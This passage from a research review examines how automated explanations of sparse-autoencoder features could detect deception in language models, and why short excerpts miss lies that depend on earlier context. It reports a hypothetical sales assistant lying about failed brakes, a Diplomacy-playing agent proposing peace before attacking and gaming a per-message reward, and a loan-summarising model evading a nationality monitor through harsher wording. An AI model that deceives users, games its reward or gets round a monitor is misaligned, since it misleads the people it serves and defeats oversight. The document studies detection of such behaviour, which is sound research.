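So the agent's experiments didn't raise the scores, but the agent did find better explanations for some features on which Delphi had failed. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature to the preposition "on", while the agent correctly linked it to nouns related to television. But the agent also lost track of early findings in long runs, and several times it revised a correct explanation into a worse one. It cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, thousands of times as much as a single-pass explanation. Explaining all of this SAE's 16,000 or so features would cost roughly $6,000 to $28,000.

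### How a more careful explanation can score lower

Delphi's explanation of one feature was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. A human expert found that the feature was active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", but the expert's explanation scored 59%.

The two explanations differ only on excerpts that contain "thus far" or "to date" but not "so far". If the expert was right, Delphi's explanation gets all of these wrong, but it made errors on only 2.5% of the test, so there can't have been many. If the expert was wrong, the longer explanation should fail only on inactive excerpts that contain "thus far" or "to date", and few random excerpts do. Either way, a scorer that applied both explanations correctly would have given them nearly the same score. Almost all of the gap must therefore come from the scorer, also Claude Haiku 4.5, misapplying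 the longer explanation. Parkhamchuk and Payne likewise think that qualifications in an explanation lead the scorer to make mistakes.

Another expert explanation, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance, although it had held up in manual tests. For the feature that predicts words about applications, the expert described what the feature makes likely to come next and scored 55%, while Delphi described the preceding text and scored 85.5%. Detection tests only where a feature is active, so the expert's low score is not evidence against that explanation.

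### Poor features or a poor score

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider two readings of these results. The first is that many features have no clean meaning, which limits how well any explanation can score. They point out that a feature's strongest excerpts often suggest a clear pattern, while the weaker ones, over 98% of all its activations, are much noisier. The best score from any of the three methods also fell as features became more diffuse, averaging 91.6% for features with at least half of their activation on a single token and 76.7% for those with less than a tenth on any one token. But each of these groups had only five features, and a diffuse feature probably needs a longer explanation, which the scorer would handle badly.

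The experts' low scores are also odd evidence for a ceiling, which should hold all three methods at about the same level. And a simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the one with the highest score beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the maximum. (Some of the script's advantage may be luck, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.)

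Other studies provide better evidence for the first reading. The experts who used Kim and colleagues' tool attributed about 45% of features to noisy activation. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 random features of an SAE for Gemma 3 27B by hand. For 155 of them, they found no coherent pattern in the excerpts with the strongest activation. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate Neuronpedia label. However, *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that agents which ran experiments improved prediction accuracy by 7.7% on features that were hard to interpret. One feature that had looked opaque turned out to be active on tokens that express conceptual parallelism. Experiments can apparently help explain at least some features that seem meaningless in a fixed set of excerpts.

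The second reading is that the score rewards the wrong thing, and the agent's behaviour fits this well. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. On one feature it tested four theories, then made 45 attempts at rewording its answer, for a gain of 2%, without investigating further. About 15% of the features they examined were output features, which the steering tool was meant to identify. The agent rarely used the tool because nothing learned from steering improves a detection or fuzzing score.

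Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI that has to meet different criteria. Its input score is

$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{2AB}{A+B},$$

where $A$ is the share of texts fitting the explanation that activate the feature, and $B$ is the share of near misses, just outside the explanation, that leave it inactive. An explanation that is much too narrow might have $A$ = 1 and $B$ = 0.5, for a score of 0.67. A separate output score measures whether the agent has correctly described the tokens that become more likely when it raises the feature.

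On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI averaged 91.4% on the input score, against 78.3% for SAGE. On the output score, it got 66.7%, against 27.8% for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' TokenChange. The comparison favours DAFI because it could revise its answers against these same scores for up to ten rounds. Still, it shows that an agent will investigate a feature's effects when they count towards the result. In a larger set of 250 features, 215 had input and output descriptions that both passed, and for 70.7% of these the two descriptions had different meanings. For example, one feature was active on text about tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia.

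In the "so far" case and for output features, the score is clearly at fault. For features with no visible pattern in their strongest excerpts, the problem is at least as likely to be the features themselves. The 27 features are too few to show which problem is more common. It is also unclear how good the experts' explanations were. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider them better because they meet the five criteria, but the experts wrote them to meet those criteria. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which studied agents on a related task, warns that expert explanations can be subjective or incomplete. A fairer test would have new readers use each explanation to tell active texts from near misses.

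### Explainers trained for the task

Running experiments on every feature takes a lot of compute, so two projects in 2026 trained explainer models instead. Neither model reads excerpts. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a chat version of the subject model and gives it a prompt with a placeholder where a concept's name would go. The method adds the feature's direction to the residual stream at that token, scaled to match what is already there. The model then writes an explanation of what the direction represents to it.

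Training starts with imitation of Neuronpedia labels for 10,000 to 40,000 features. Experiments come in at the next stage. For each of several thousand other features, the explainer writes six candidate explanations. Another language model writes four texts of 15 to 30 words from each candidate, and the subject model processes them. The candidate's reward is the highest activation in any of its texts:

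$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T_e} a(t),$$

where $T_e$ is the set of texts written from explanation $e$, and $a(t)$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. If the four activations are 0, 3, 12 and 40, the reward is 40. Training then makes the best candidate more likely and a clearly worse one less likely. He and colleagues do this twice, using the improved explainer to write the second round of candidates.

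In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, generative accuracy was 58% for SAEExplainer, 56% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for the default Neuronpedia labels. SAEExplainer's lead over Claude was larger in layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, at 54% to 44%. In a test by He and colleagues, three people used the explanations to decide which of two texts activated a feature. On average, they were right on 43.7 of 50 features with SAEExplainer, 40.7 with Claude's labels and 31 with the default ones. Guessing would give 25. This is stronger evidence than generative accuracy, because the two texts were close in meaning and the test differs from the training reward.

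The reward has two weaknesses. Only one of the four texts has to succeed, so a fairly broad explanation can still score well. None of the texts is meant to leave the feature inactive, so an explanation that is too narrow is not penalised. SAEExplainer described one feature as film titles that include the word "Hates". A text with three such titles activated it at 12.4, about four times the highest value on record. This is good evidence that the word "Hates" matters, but no evidence that film titles do. Testing that would require a text with "hates" in an ordinary sentence. He and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. When they increased the number of candidates per feature, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell. They conclude that optimising for maximum activation sacrifices broader meaning.

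SAEVerbalizer, from Meng and colleagues, also works from the feature's direction alone, but it learns only by imitating Neuronpedia labels, with no reward based on activations. Because many of these labels are unreliable, a language model first filters them by checking that the excerpts share a pattern and that the label describes it. After training on 48,000 filtered examples from layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, the model's explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% and 56.1% of unseen features in two general test sets, and for 80.5% in a third set limited to features that the SAE's design gives priority. Before training, the rate was 1% to 3%. The training also carried over to a different SAE on the same layer, with agreement of 56% to 66%.

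The main practical gain is that the trained explainer can label a new SAE without another pass through a large body of text. The accuracy of its labels is less clear. Meng and colleagues point out that agreement with Neuronpedia isn't the same as accuracy, and their judge model counts two explanations as agreeing even if one is much broader than the other. Results were also worse in later layers, falling to about 25% in layer 53 on the two general sets. The filter is a further limitation for studying deception, because it reads at most 18 tokens on either side of the strongest activation and drops any feature whose excerpts have no common pattern within that span. If a feature depended on something much earlier in a conversation, the filter would probably remove it from both the training data and the tests.

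### What experiments could add for deception

If a feature labelled "statements about software tests" is active at "pass" when the software assistant writes "I have run all the tests and they pass," an agent could prepare two conversations that both end with this sentence. An earlier log would show the tests passing in one conversation and failing in the other. The words near "pass" are identical, so any difference in activation must come from the earlier text. In a third conversation, the log could be missing and a colleague could wrongly report that the tests had passed. The assistant's sentence would be false, but it would have no reason to doubt it. A feature that was active here as well would be tracking falsehood rather than lying.

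In all three conversations, the subject model only reads a sentence that the agent wrote in the assistant's turn. To study deception by the model itself, the agent would have to set up a situation where the model chooses to write the false sentence, which is harder to arrange and repeat.

The systems described here don't run tests like this. SAGE's instructions for follow-up tests specify sentences of three to ten words, SAEExplainer's texts are at most 30 words long, and one of DAFI's tools inserts single tokens into templates as short as "The". Longer texts would cost more but pose no technical problem. Agents might still design the comparisons badly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gave agents a related task, explaining groups of model components that work together. Stronger models usually proposed well-grounded hypotheses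 but often failed to validate them because their test plans were incomplete or their code didn't run.

Even after a successful experiment, an accurate explanation might score no better than a vague one. Suppose the agent discovers that the feature is active only when an earlier log contradicts the sentence, and includes this condition in its explanation. Delphi's excerpts are short, so a scorer would see the sentence but not the log. If the scorer ignored the condition and answered yes for every report of passing tests, the explanation would score the same as "statements about software tests". If it applied the condition and answered no every time for lack of evidence, the score would drop to 50%. An agent that revises its explanation to raise the score would therefore do best to delete the condition.

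## Why short excerpts hide behaviour that depends on a whole conversation

A car dealer might use a language model as a sales assistant. The assistant's instructions begin with notes about a used car, which mention at token 40 that its brakes failed inspection. A customer asks about the mileage, the colour and the finance terms, then about safety. At token 900, the assistant answers, "The brakes are in good order." A second conversation is identical except that the notes say the brakes passed, so the assistant's answer is true.

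A 32-token excerpt around that sentence is identical in the two conversations. Suppose the subject model has a feature that is active on "good order" in the first conversation and inactive in the second. An explainer given the excerpt from the first conversation has a sentence about brakes and no sign that anything is wrong. The feature's other excerpts might include a report that software passed its tests and a landlord's assurance that a flat has no damp. The label "reassuring statements about the condition of something" would fit all of these excerpts.

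A better explainer would not solve this problem. Another feature might be active on every reassurance, true or false. If the 40 excerpts for the first feature could just as well have come from this one, no explainer could tell from them which feature it was describing. This assumes that lies are worded like honest statements. If the assistant is more emphatic or gives less detail when it lies, the excerpts contain a clue. But a label based on wording, such as "emphatic reassurance", would miss a calm lie.

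### Where the information is lost

A pipeline like Delphi would lose the inspection report at several separate stages, so fixing one of them might not help.

The pipeline may sample no such conversations, since ordinary web pages presumably include very few. OpenAI warned in 2023 that because its own explanations describe correlations, even a high-scoring one could do very poorly on texts unlike those it came from.

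The subject model may also never process the two passages together. If Delphi split the dealer's conversation into its usual batches of 256 tokens, the inspection report would be in the first batch and the sentence about the brakes in the fourth, so no activation at that sentence could depend on the report. A feature for lying would then presumably stay inactive, though the settings alone don't establish this.

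Paulo and colleagues found fewer silent features with longer batches, which gives this inference some support. But changing the collection of text made a bigger difference, so most of the silent features were apparently silent more because of which text was used than because of its length. Counts of silent features also miss a subtler failure. A feature for contradictions at any distance would be active on contradictions within 256 tokens, so it would not be counted as silent, even though its excerpts would contain no distant contradictions.

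Even if the model reads all 900 tokens, Delphi's explainer gets only 32 of them. The report is 860 tokens before the sentence, so an excerpt containing the sentence leaves out the report.

The number of excerpts matters too. Suppose the contradicting note is close enough to the lie to appear in the excerpt in one case out of 20. This figure is invented, and the real rate could be much lower. OpenAI's method uses five excerpts, which would include at least one such case only 23% of the time. Delphi's 40 would include two on average, but its instructions allow the explainer to leave out excerpts that don't help, so it would probably write a label for the other 38.

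Finally, even the full conversation doesn't contain the model's belief or aim. It shows what the assistant read and wrote, but not whether the model connected the two or why it wrote the sentence. The model may have lost track of the note, taken it to be about another car, or wanted to make the sale. A reader can guess, but these are facts about the model, so its activations are a more direct place to look. This point follows from what it means to lie and doesn't rest on any experiment.

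### How much text each method uses

Some newer work gives the explainer more text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) has Claude describe each feature from 25 whole turns, where a turn is one message from the user or the assistant. The table compares this with earlier methods.

| Method | Text per feature | Total tokens | Could one excerpt include both the lie and the report? |
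|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 5 excerpts of 64 tokens | 320 | No |
| Delphi (Paulo and colleagues) | 40 excerpts of 32 tokens | 1,280 | No |
| SAEVerbalizer's filter (Meng and colleagues) | Up to 12 excerpts, with up to 18 tokens on each side of the strongest activation | At most 444 | No |
| Turn-averaged SAEs (Der and colleagues) | 25 whole turns | About 4,200 | Only if both are in the same turn |

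The total for turn-averaged SAEs is based on turns of average length, about 168 tokens in the data. In the dealer's conversation, the report is in the instructions and the lie is in a later message, so even an excerpt containing the whole turn with the lie would leave out the report.

SAEVerbalizer's trained explainer reads no excerpts, so the figures given for SAEVerbalizer apply to the filter that selects the explainer's training labels. The filter's instructions also favour local patterns. The judge model must evaluate "the localized property" of the most active token, and must not count an unrelated token as a match because the context mentions the condition elsewhere. Even with longer excerpts, the filter would probably reject an accurate label such as "claims that an earlier note contradicts".

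Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to describe long-range features badly, and left those features for later work partly because longer excerpts cost more to process. They also pointed out that cheap scoring makes it easy to discard bad explanations. But that only works if a bad explanation of a long-range feature scores badly, and the explanation "reassuring statements about the condition of something" would probably score well on detection, since few random excerpts contain any reassurance.

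A feature can be long-range in two senses. It may stay active over a long passage, as a feature for legal prose would, or it may activate on a single word because of something much earlier in the text. Two recent SAE designs mainly focus on properties that extend over many tokens. The lie about the brakes, however, depends on a distant fact and may occupy only a few words.

### Temporal SAEs

Many SAE features respond to something trivial, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, think this is more likely due to the training method than to language models representing little else. An ordinary SAE treats each token as a separate example, so its training doesn't favour features that stay active while the topic stays the same.

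Their alternative sets aside 20% of the features as high-level ones, and adds a term to the training objective that encourages these features to be similar at neighbouring tokens. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the list of high-level feature activations at token $t$ of text $i$, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. The main part of the term is

$$-\log \frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_j \exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})},$$

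where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch. With two texts, a token that has a similarity of 0.9 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to the other text's token gives a loss of 0.37. If both similarities are 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The comparison with other texts is necessary because, without it, the SAE could reduce the loss by making the high-level features constant.

As intended, the high-level features in Gemma 2 2B changed less from token to token than the corresponding features of a standard design (0.10 against 0.15 on a measure of jumpiness). They were also better for identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from. When Bhalla and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in a dataset that people had rated for harmlessness, they found features for crime and violent behaviour with the temporal SAE and for "specific bicycle components" with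 the standard one.

When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts end to end, some features stayed active after the text that had triggered them ended, which is encouraging for the brakes example. The researchers suggest that the model may retain past context, and that the SAE can pick this up.

The explanation scores did not reflect this improvement. On Gemma 2 2B, the temporal SAE and two standard designs all scored 0.83. On Pythia-160M, the temporal SAE scored 0.81 and the simplest design 0.85. This may be because the scores mostly measure whether a label identifies the excerpts where a feature is active, and "The" at the start of a sentence is as easy to recognise as a topic. Explanation scores are therefore not a reliable way to tell whether an SAE has become better at representing context.

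Encouraging similarity between neighbouring tokens may be wrong for detecting lies. If the assistant answers honestly about mileage and colour and then lies in one sentence, the change is abrupt. A feature for the lie would increase the new term in the loss, at least where it switches on and off, so training might leave it out of the high-level set.

### Turn-averaged SAEs

Der and colleagues make a related criticism of temporal SAEs, which is that features for concepts often activate at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly. Their own method ignores the order of the tokens within a turn. For a turn with the set of tokens $T$, they average the residual stream,

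$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} x_t,$$

and train an ordinary SAE to rebuild $\bar{x}$. The subject model is Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and the training data are about 1.58 million assistant turns from a public collection of chats. The SAE has 32,768 features, of which about 128 are active for each turn, however long it is. An SAE that reads single tokens would give up to 128 for every token.

Averaging filters out detail about individual words because that detail varies from token to token. Suppose a 200-token turn is about car safety. The direction for this topic has a strength of 2 at every token, and the direction for the word "brakes" has a strength of 10 at the four places where the word appears and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over the turn, the topic still has a strength of 2, but the word has a strength of only 0.2 (4 × 10 / 200). Der and colleagues compare this to a low-pass filter,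 which keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones.

Averaging could hide a lie in the same way. If a direction for falsehood had a strength of 10 on the three tokens "in good order" and zero elsewhere, its average over the turn would be 0.15. The method therefore relies on the model spreading the relevant information over much of the turn. Der and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes concentrate information instead, for example by summarising a sentence at its full stop, and they leave the consequences for averaging to later work.

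#### The wrong answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduces turn-averaged features with an example in which a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. The active turn-averaged features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and another for confidently stating false mathematical facts. The features from the per-token SAE were about digits and arithmetic, and none were about the answer being wrong.

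Short excerpts tend to miss this kind of property, but the example has weaknesses as evidence. Der and colleagues found it by browsing 316,000 held-out turns for illustrative contrasts, so it doesn't show how often the method has this advantage. The label may also be more specific than the feature. If assistants in the data nearly always get such puzzles wrong, a feature active on every answer to them would have the same strongest examples and the same label. Rerunning the sentence with 88 in place of 95 would help settle this.

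A false answer is also not necessarily a lie, and nothing suggests that the model knew the right answer and withheld it. The error is visible in the turn itself, because the assistant repeated the condition about the digit 9 before breaking it. An explainer that can do ordinary arithmetic can detect the error in 25 such turns. It could not detect the falsehood in 25 turns where assistants wrongly report that brakes are in good order, because it is given each turn without the earlier ones.

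#### The judged comparisons

Der and colleagues also ran comparisons on 2,000 held-out turns. For each turn, they listed feature labels from three kinds of SAE: turn-averaged, per-token, and a nested design in which half the features must rebuild the turn's average while the full set rebuilds each token. Per-token and nested features have a value at every token, so the researchers ranked them by either their sum or their maximum over the turn.

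They then measured discrimination and coverage. For discrimination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick the right turn from ten, using only the labels. For coverage, it read a summary of the turn with 24 fields, such as topic, tone and factuality, and chose which of two lists described the turn more completely. They also measured coverage without a judge, by using a text-embedding model to compute the similarity between the labels and the summary.

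| Features | Right turn out of ten | Average win rate on coverage | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 0.663 |
| Per-token, by maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 0.617 |
| Per-token, by sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 0.647 |
| Nested, by sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 0.658 |
| Nested, by maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 0.640 |

So per-token features are best for telling turns apart, because a rare word is often enough to identify one. Turn-averaged features give the fuller description. They won 79.7% of direct comparisons with the per-token features ranked by maximum. (The shorter account from Anthropic gives 77%, and asks readers to treat its contents as preliminary.)

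The size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge. In a check with four set-ups, turn-averaged features had an average win rate of 83% with Sonnet in its normal mode, but 49% when the researchers supplied the beginning of Sonnet's answer. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, supplying the beginning raised the rate from 63% to 83%. Three of the four results favour turn-averaged features, and Der and colleagues reasonably attribute the fourth to a fault in the judge. Turn-averaged features also score higher on the similarity measure, but the differences are small.

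Some of the advantage might also come from the labels instead of the features. Claude read whole turns when it labelled the turn-averaged features, but for the per-token ones it read examples with individual tokens marked, which probably encourages labels about tokens. Der and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Labelling the per-token features from whole turns as well would test its effect. If their labels improved a lot, too little context during labelling would be much of the problem; otherwise, the features themselves would be too local.

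The comparisons also don't measure sensitivity to earlier turns, which the brakes example requires. Claude wrote the summaries from single turns, so a feature's response to something 860 tokens earlier would not count in its favour.

#### Features for false statements

Der and colleagues also looked for features related to bad behaviour. They had Qwen answer questions under pairs of opposite system prompts and ranked features by how much more active they were under one prompt than the other. When the prompt told the model to cause harm, the feature "Asserting false or inverted statements as if they were true" ranked ninth on the turn-averaged list and was 71 times as active as under the opposite prompt.

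The feature with that label did not make the top ten when the prompt told the model to invent facts and present them confidently. The label sounds close to what someone looking for deception would want, and this prompt ought to be the feature's best case. The top feature was instead "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", nearly the opposite of the instruction. This suggests that at least one of the two labels is a poor guide to what its feature tracks. The per-token SAE also found relevant features in these tests, so averaging was not essential.

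#### Tracing a feature back to earlier turns

Another approach is to find which earlier text made a later feature active. An attribution graph estimates this by calculating how much each feature contributes to later ones. Graphs of long conversations are usually too big to read, but averaging over each turn makes them smaller. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, with SAEs on four layers, averaging reduces the number of candidate nodes from about 128,000 to about 5,000.

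Der and colleagues studied a 14-turn conversation in which an assistant first refused requests, then complied, and then repeated itself meaninglessly. They traced the repetition to a feature for jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), and from there to features for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they used per-token features instead, the trace led to chemical names and JSON, a data format. They assembled the graph of these links by hand, for this one conversation.

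A more systematic test gave weaker results. The researchers wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs, each giving a different instruction, and eight questions that each called for one of those instructions. They measured the share of attribution to the system prompt that went to the relevant paragraph, and compared it with the share for a neutral request. With turn-averaged features, the share rose for all eight questions, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For "What is 347 multiplied by 28?", the mathematics paragraph's share rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. Per-token features did about as well.

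For the dealer's assistant, the equivalent result would be a small rise in the share that goes to the inspection report when the customer asks about safety. That would be evidence that the report affected the answer, and no short excerpt could provide that evidence. But the share should also rise if the assistant told the customer about the failed inspection, so someone would still have to work out how the report affected the answer.

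### Longer excerpts

Showing the explainer the whole conversation is the obvious remedy, but it was hardly possible in 2023 because of token limits. Lee and colleagues found that OpenAI's prompt averaged 2,338 tokens, while most of the explainers they used had a limit of about 4,096. In OpenAI's layout, a 900-token conversation would have taken up about 3,600 tokens.

Cost is now a smaller obstacle. Forty excerpts of 1,024 tokens are about 41,000 tokens per feature, 32 times as many as Delphi uses. If the price rose in proportion, explaining a million features would cost about $6,400 instead of $200, and explaining one SAE with 16,384 features would cost about $105. Scoring by detection on 100 excerpts of that length would cost more, roughly $40,000 per million features, based on Paulo and colleagues' token counts. These costs are large for a whole suite of SAEs but manageable for one.

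An explainer may not find the pattern, however. In the brakes example, it would have to compare the marked sentence with about 50 others in the same conversation, repeat this for 40 conversations, and recognise that each one contains a contradiction. The contradictions would have no words in common, while the conversations would share many irrelevant details, such as polite customers and questions about price, that could lead to a wrong label. A strong model might succeed if instructed to look for contradictions, but Delphi's explainer is instructed to look for what the marked text has in common.

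Existing experiments provide little evidence about how longer excerpts would affect explanations. Lee and colleagues found that adding brackets and activation values to a simple prompt made GPT-3.5's explanations slightly worse, and suggested that explainers struggle with too much complexity. But GPT-4 showed no significant difference, and current models are far stronger than either. Paulo and colleagues varied excerpt length slightly, and the median fuzzing score stayed between 0.74 and 0.76. They recorded activations in short batches, so features that depend on distant text had little chance to affect the result. A better test would use features already known to depend on text hundreds of tokens earlier.

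Some of the missing information would not be in the longer excerpt either. If a message at token 500 reported that a mechanic had repaired the brakes, the full conversation would show that the assistant's sentence was honest. But if the notes didn't mention the brakes, and the model had learned during training that the manufacturer recalled this type of car over its brakes, the assistant would be hiding something that appears nowhere in the conversation. And if the model had misread the inspection report, its mistake would look exactly like a lie in the transcript.

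### Summaries of whole transcripts

Another approach is to have a language model summarise long texts without using features. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. They trained Qwen3-235B to play the game and studied how its behaviour changed during training. Each transcript was about 50,000 tokens long and included the agent's private reasoning and diary as well as its messages and orders.

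For the summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed each of 900 transcripts to about 10,000 tokens, then summarised the summaries from each stage of training. Claude Opus 4.5 used the results to propose 14 hypotheses about what had changed. For the features, a different model, Gemma 3 27B, read the transcripts in pieces of 1,024 tokens, and an SAE with 262,000 features processed its activations. The researchers selected features whose activity rose or fell during training, had a language model label them, and grouped those with similar labels.

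The summaries showed broad strategic trends, such as coordinated alliances against Germany. One hypothesis, "Increasing Diplomatic Deception", was that the agent often proposed peace or a demilitarised zone immediately before attacking. To notice this, a reader has to compare a message with the orders that followed it. In the closest group of features, "Machiavellian Self-Reflection", the agent writes about its own manipulation, which can be visible in a single diary entry.

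The features revealed behaviour that the summaries missed, including ultimatums and a habit of adopting a Napoleonic persona. They also led the researchers to an odd side effect of the reward, which gave the agent a small bonus for each message. Late in training, the agent sent more duplicate messages and also began to write duplicate diary entries, even though the diary entries earned nothing.

Yan and colleagues had three developers of the game environment judge whether each hypothesis was helpful. They then asked language models, with and without the hypothesis, which of two 250-token samples came from later in training. The last column shows how many hypotheses made a significant difference.

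| Source of hypotheses | Share of ratings that were "helpful" | Useful on 250-token samples |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of features | 85% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 9 of 20 |

The experts liked the summaries best, but the summaries did worst on the samples. A later study with 32 volunteers had a similar result for deception. People who knew the hypothesis about deception chose the later sample only 25% of the time, 23 percentage points below the baseline. (The volunteers gave 277 responses across 18 hypotheses, or about 15 for each, so the figure for any one of them is very uncertain.)

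The summaries may still be right, because the test has the same defect as a short excerpt. A peace proposal looks the same in a 250-token sample whether or not an attack follows. Yan and colleagues suspect that this put the summary hypotheses at a disadvantage. But the summarising models may instead have described a trend that wasn't there, and the test can't rule that out. Judges who read whole transcripts from early and late in training could settle the matter.

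The summaries could describe deception in Diplomacy because the game leaves a written record of what the agent promised and what it did. A summary of the dealer's conversation could likewise point out that the assistant had contradicted the inspection report, but it would describe only the text. The features in this study are also limited to the text, because they come from Gemma processing the transcripts, not from the Qwen model that played the game. If Qwen planned a betrayal without hinting at it in writing, neither method would have had access to the plan.

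## Deciding which outputs count as deception

If an explainer labels a feature "deception", researchers need known examples of both deceptive and honest outputs to check the label. Such examples are hard to identify because the words alone don't show what the model believed or wanted.

### Lies, mistakes and other misleading outputs

The dealer's sales assistant could write something untrue or misleading about the car's brakes for very different reasons.

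| Kind of output | Example |
|---|---|
| False statement | The notes wrongly record that the brakes passed inspection. The assistant believes them and tells the customer that the brakes are in good order. |
| Lie | The notes record that the brakes failed. The assistant understands this, but tells the customer they are in good order so that he will buy the car. |
| Concealment without a false statement | The customer asks whether the car is safe. The assistant lists its six airbags and new tyres, and leaves out the brakes. |
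| Role-play | The customer asks for a comic scene with a crooked dealer. In character, the assistant writes that the brakes are perfect. |
| Reflex | Training rewarded reassuring answers. The assistant now answers "in good order" to any question about condition, whatever is in the notes. |

Researchers don't agree on which of these to count. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is meant to make someone else believe it. Liars' Bench, a 2025 dataset by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, requires only that the model states something it believes to be false. EleutherAI gives an example in which a model explained that Ankara is in Turkey, announced that it would give a deceptive answer for the purpose of the exercise, and then wrote that Ankara is in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench counts this as a lie, although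 no reader would be misinformed. Neither definition covers the salesman who talks about airbags.

Researchers also disagree about role-play. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count a model as lying if it plays a flat-earther and writes that the Earth is flat, because the same model disagrees when it answers as an ordinary assistant. They do this for a practical reason, which is that the user reads the same falsehood either way. That makes sense for a filter on outputs, but a feature that is active on such responses could be a feature for playing a character rather than for deception.

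### Why good examples are hard to get

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the lack of reliable examples is the main obstacle to detecting strategic deception, which it defines as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. The paper is about detectors in general, but its argument applies equally to a feature labelled "deception".

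They start from how people attribute beliefs to anyone. Beliefs, desires and actions are connected, so knowing two helps predict the third. This works fairly well with animals, because we can guess that they want food, safety or a mate. With a language model, researchers are unsure about both the beliefs and the goals, so many combinations of the two fit the same output. In an ordinary conversation, the model also only makes statements, so researchers have no other behaviour to compare them with.

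Smith and colleagues then show how this causes trouble in existing tests. One difficulty is telling a plan from a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs is acting on a view of what the opponent will think. One could test which description fits the dog by watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. Similar experiments are possible with models, but the answer isn't always obvious. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. The model could have been planning to hide its reasons, but Smith and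 colleagues guess that it had just picked up a habit of harsher wording.

Role-play is a second difficulty, because researchers usually get a model to deceive by putting it in a story. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own ramrod posture and professional calm in its answer, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often said an AI safety researcher.

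A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to give up the claim. With the MASK personas, Gemini nearly always gave up the persona's claims once it was told it could stop role-playing. So "I am Qwen" might be sincere, even though Gemini would deny it in another conversation.

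There are several ways around these problems, and Smith and colleagues think that none of them is enough:

- Researchers could look for any statement the model knows to be false, and ignore intent. They would still have to establish what it knows.
- They could rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before answering. An explicit plan to deceive makes a good label, but a test built from such cases contains only deception that the model has put into words. A feature for talk about deceiving would do well on it.
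- They could train a model to hold a particular belief and lie about it. But training may produce only a reflex, and they would have to check the belief in the same ways as before.
- They could collect deception that occurs naturally. Such cases have more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in these settings at all.
- They could hope that a detector built on simple cases also works on strategic ones. It might, but without strategic examples nobody could show that it did.

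They are still fairly optimistic about the longer term. They propose extra experiments to rule out role-play in existing datasets, and case studies comparing a belief that persists when the context changes with one that doesn't. They also favour studying agents on complex tasks, where a model's actions can contradict its claims, and using games in which lying sometimes helps a player win. If two equally good players each win half the time, and one wins more after getting a lie detector, the detector is probably useful. This test doesn't require anyone to label statements. However, the detector could improve a player's results without detecting lies. In the game Werewolf, it might only have learned to recognise who is a werewolf.

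### Comparing statements with beliefs

Most datasets use some version of the method in MASK. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model gets a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false. Separately, it gets a neutral question about the same proposition three times, plus two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A judge model identifies the answer each response commits to, and a program compares these answers. If the answer to the first prompt contradicts a consistent neutral answer, MASK records a lie. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, it records that the model has no belief. MASK therefore counts a model that is wrong about the poverty rate but consistent as inaccurate but honest.

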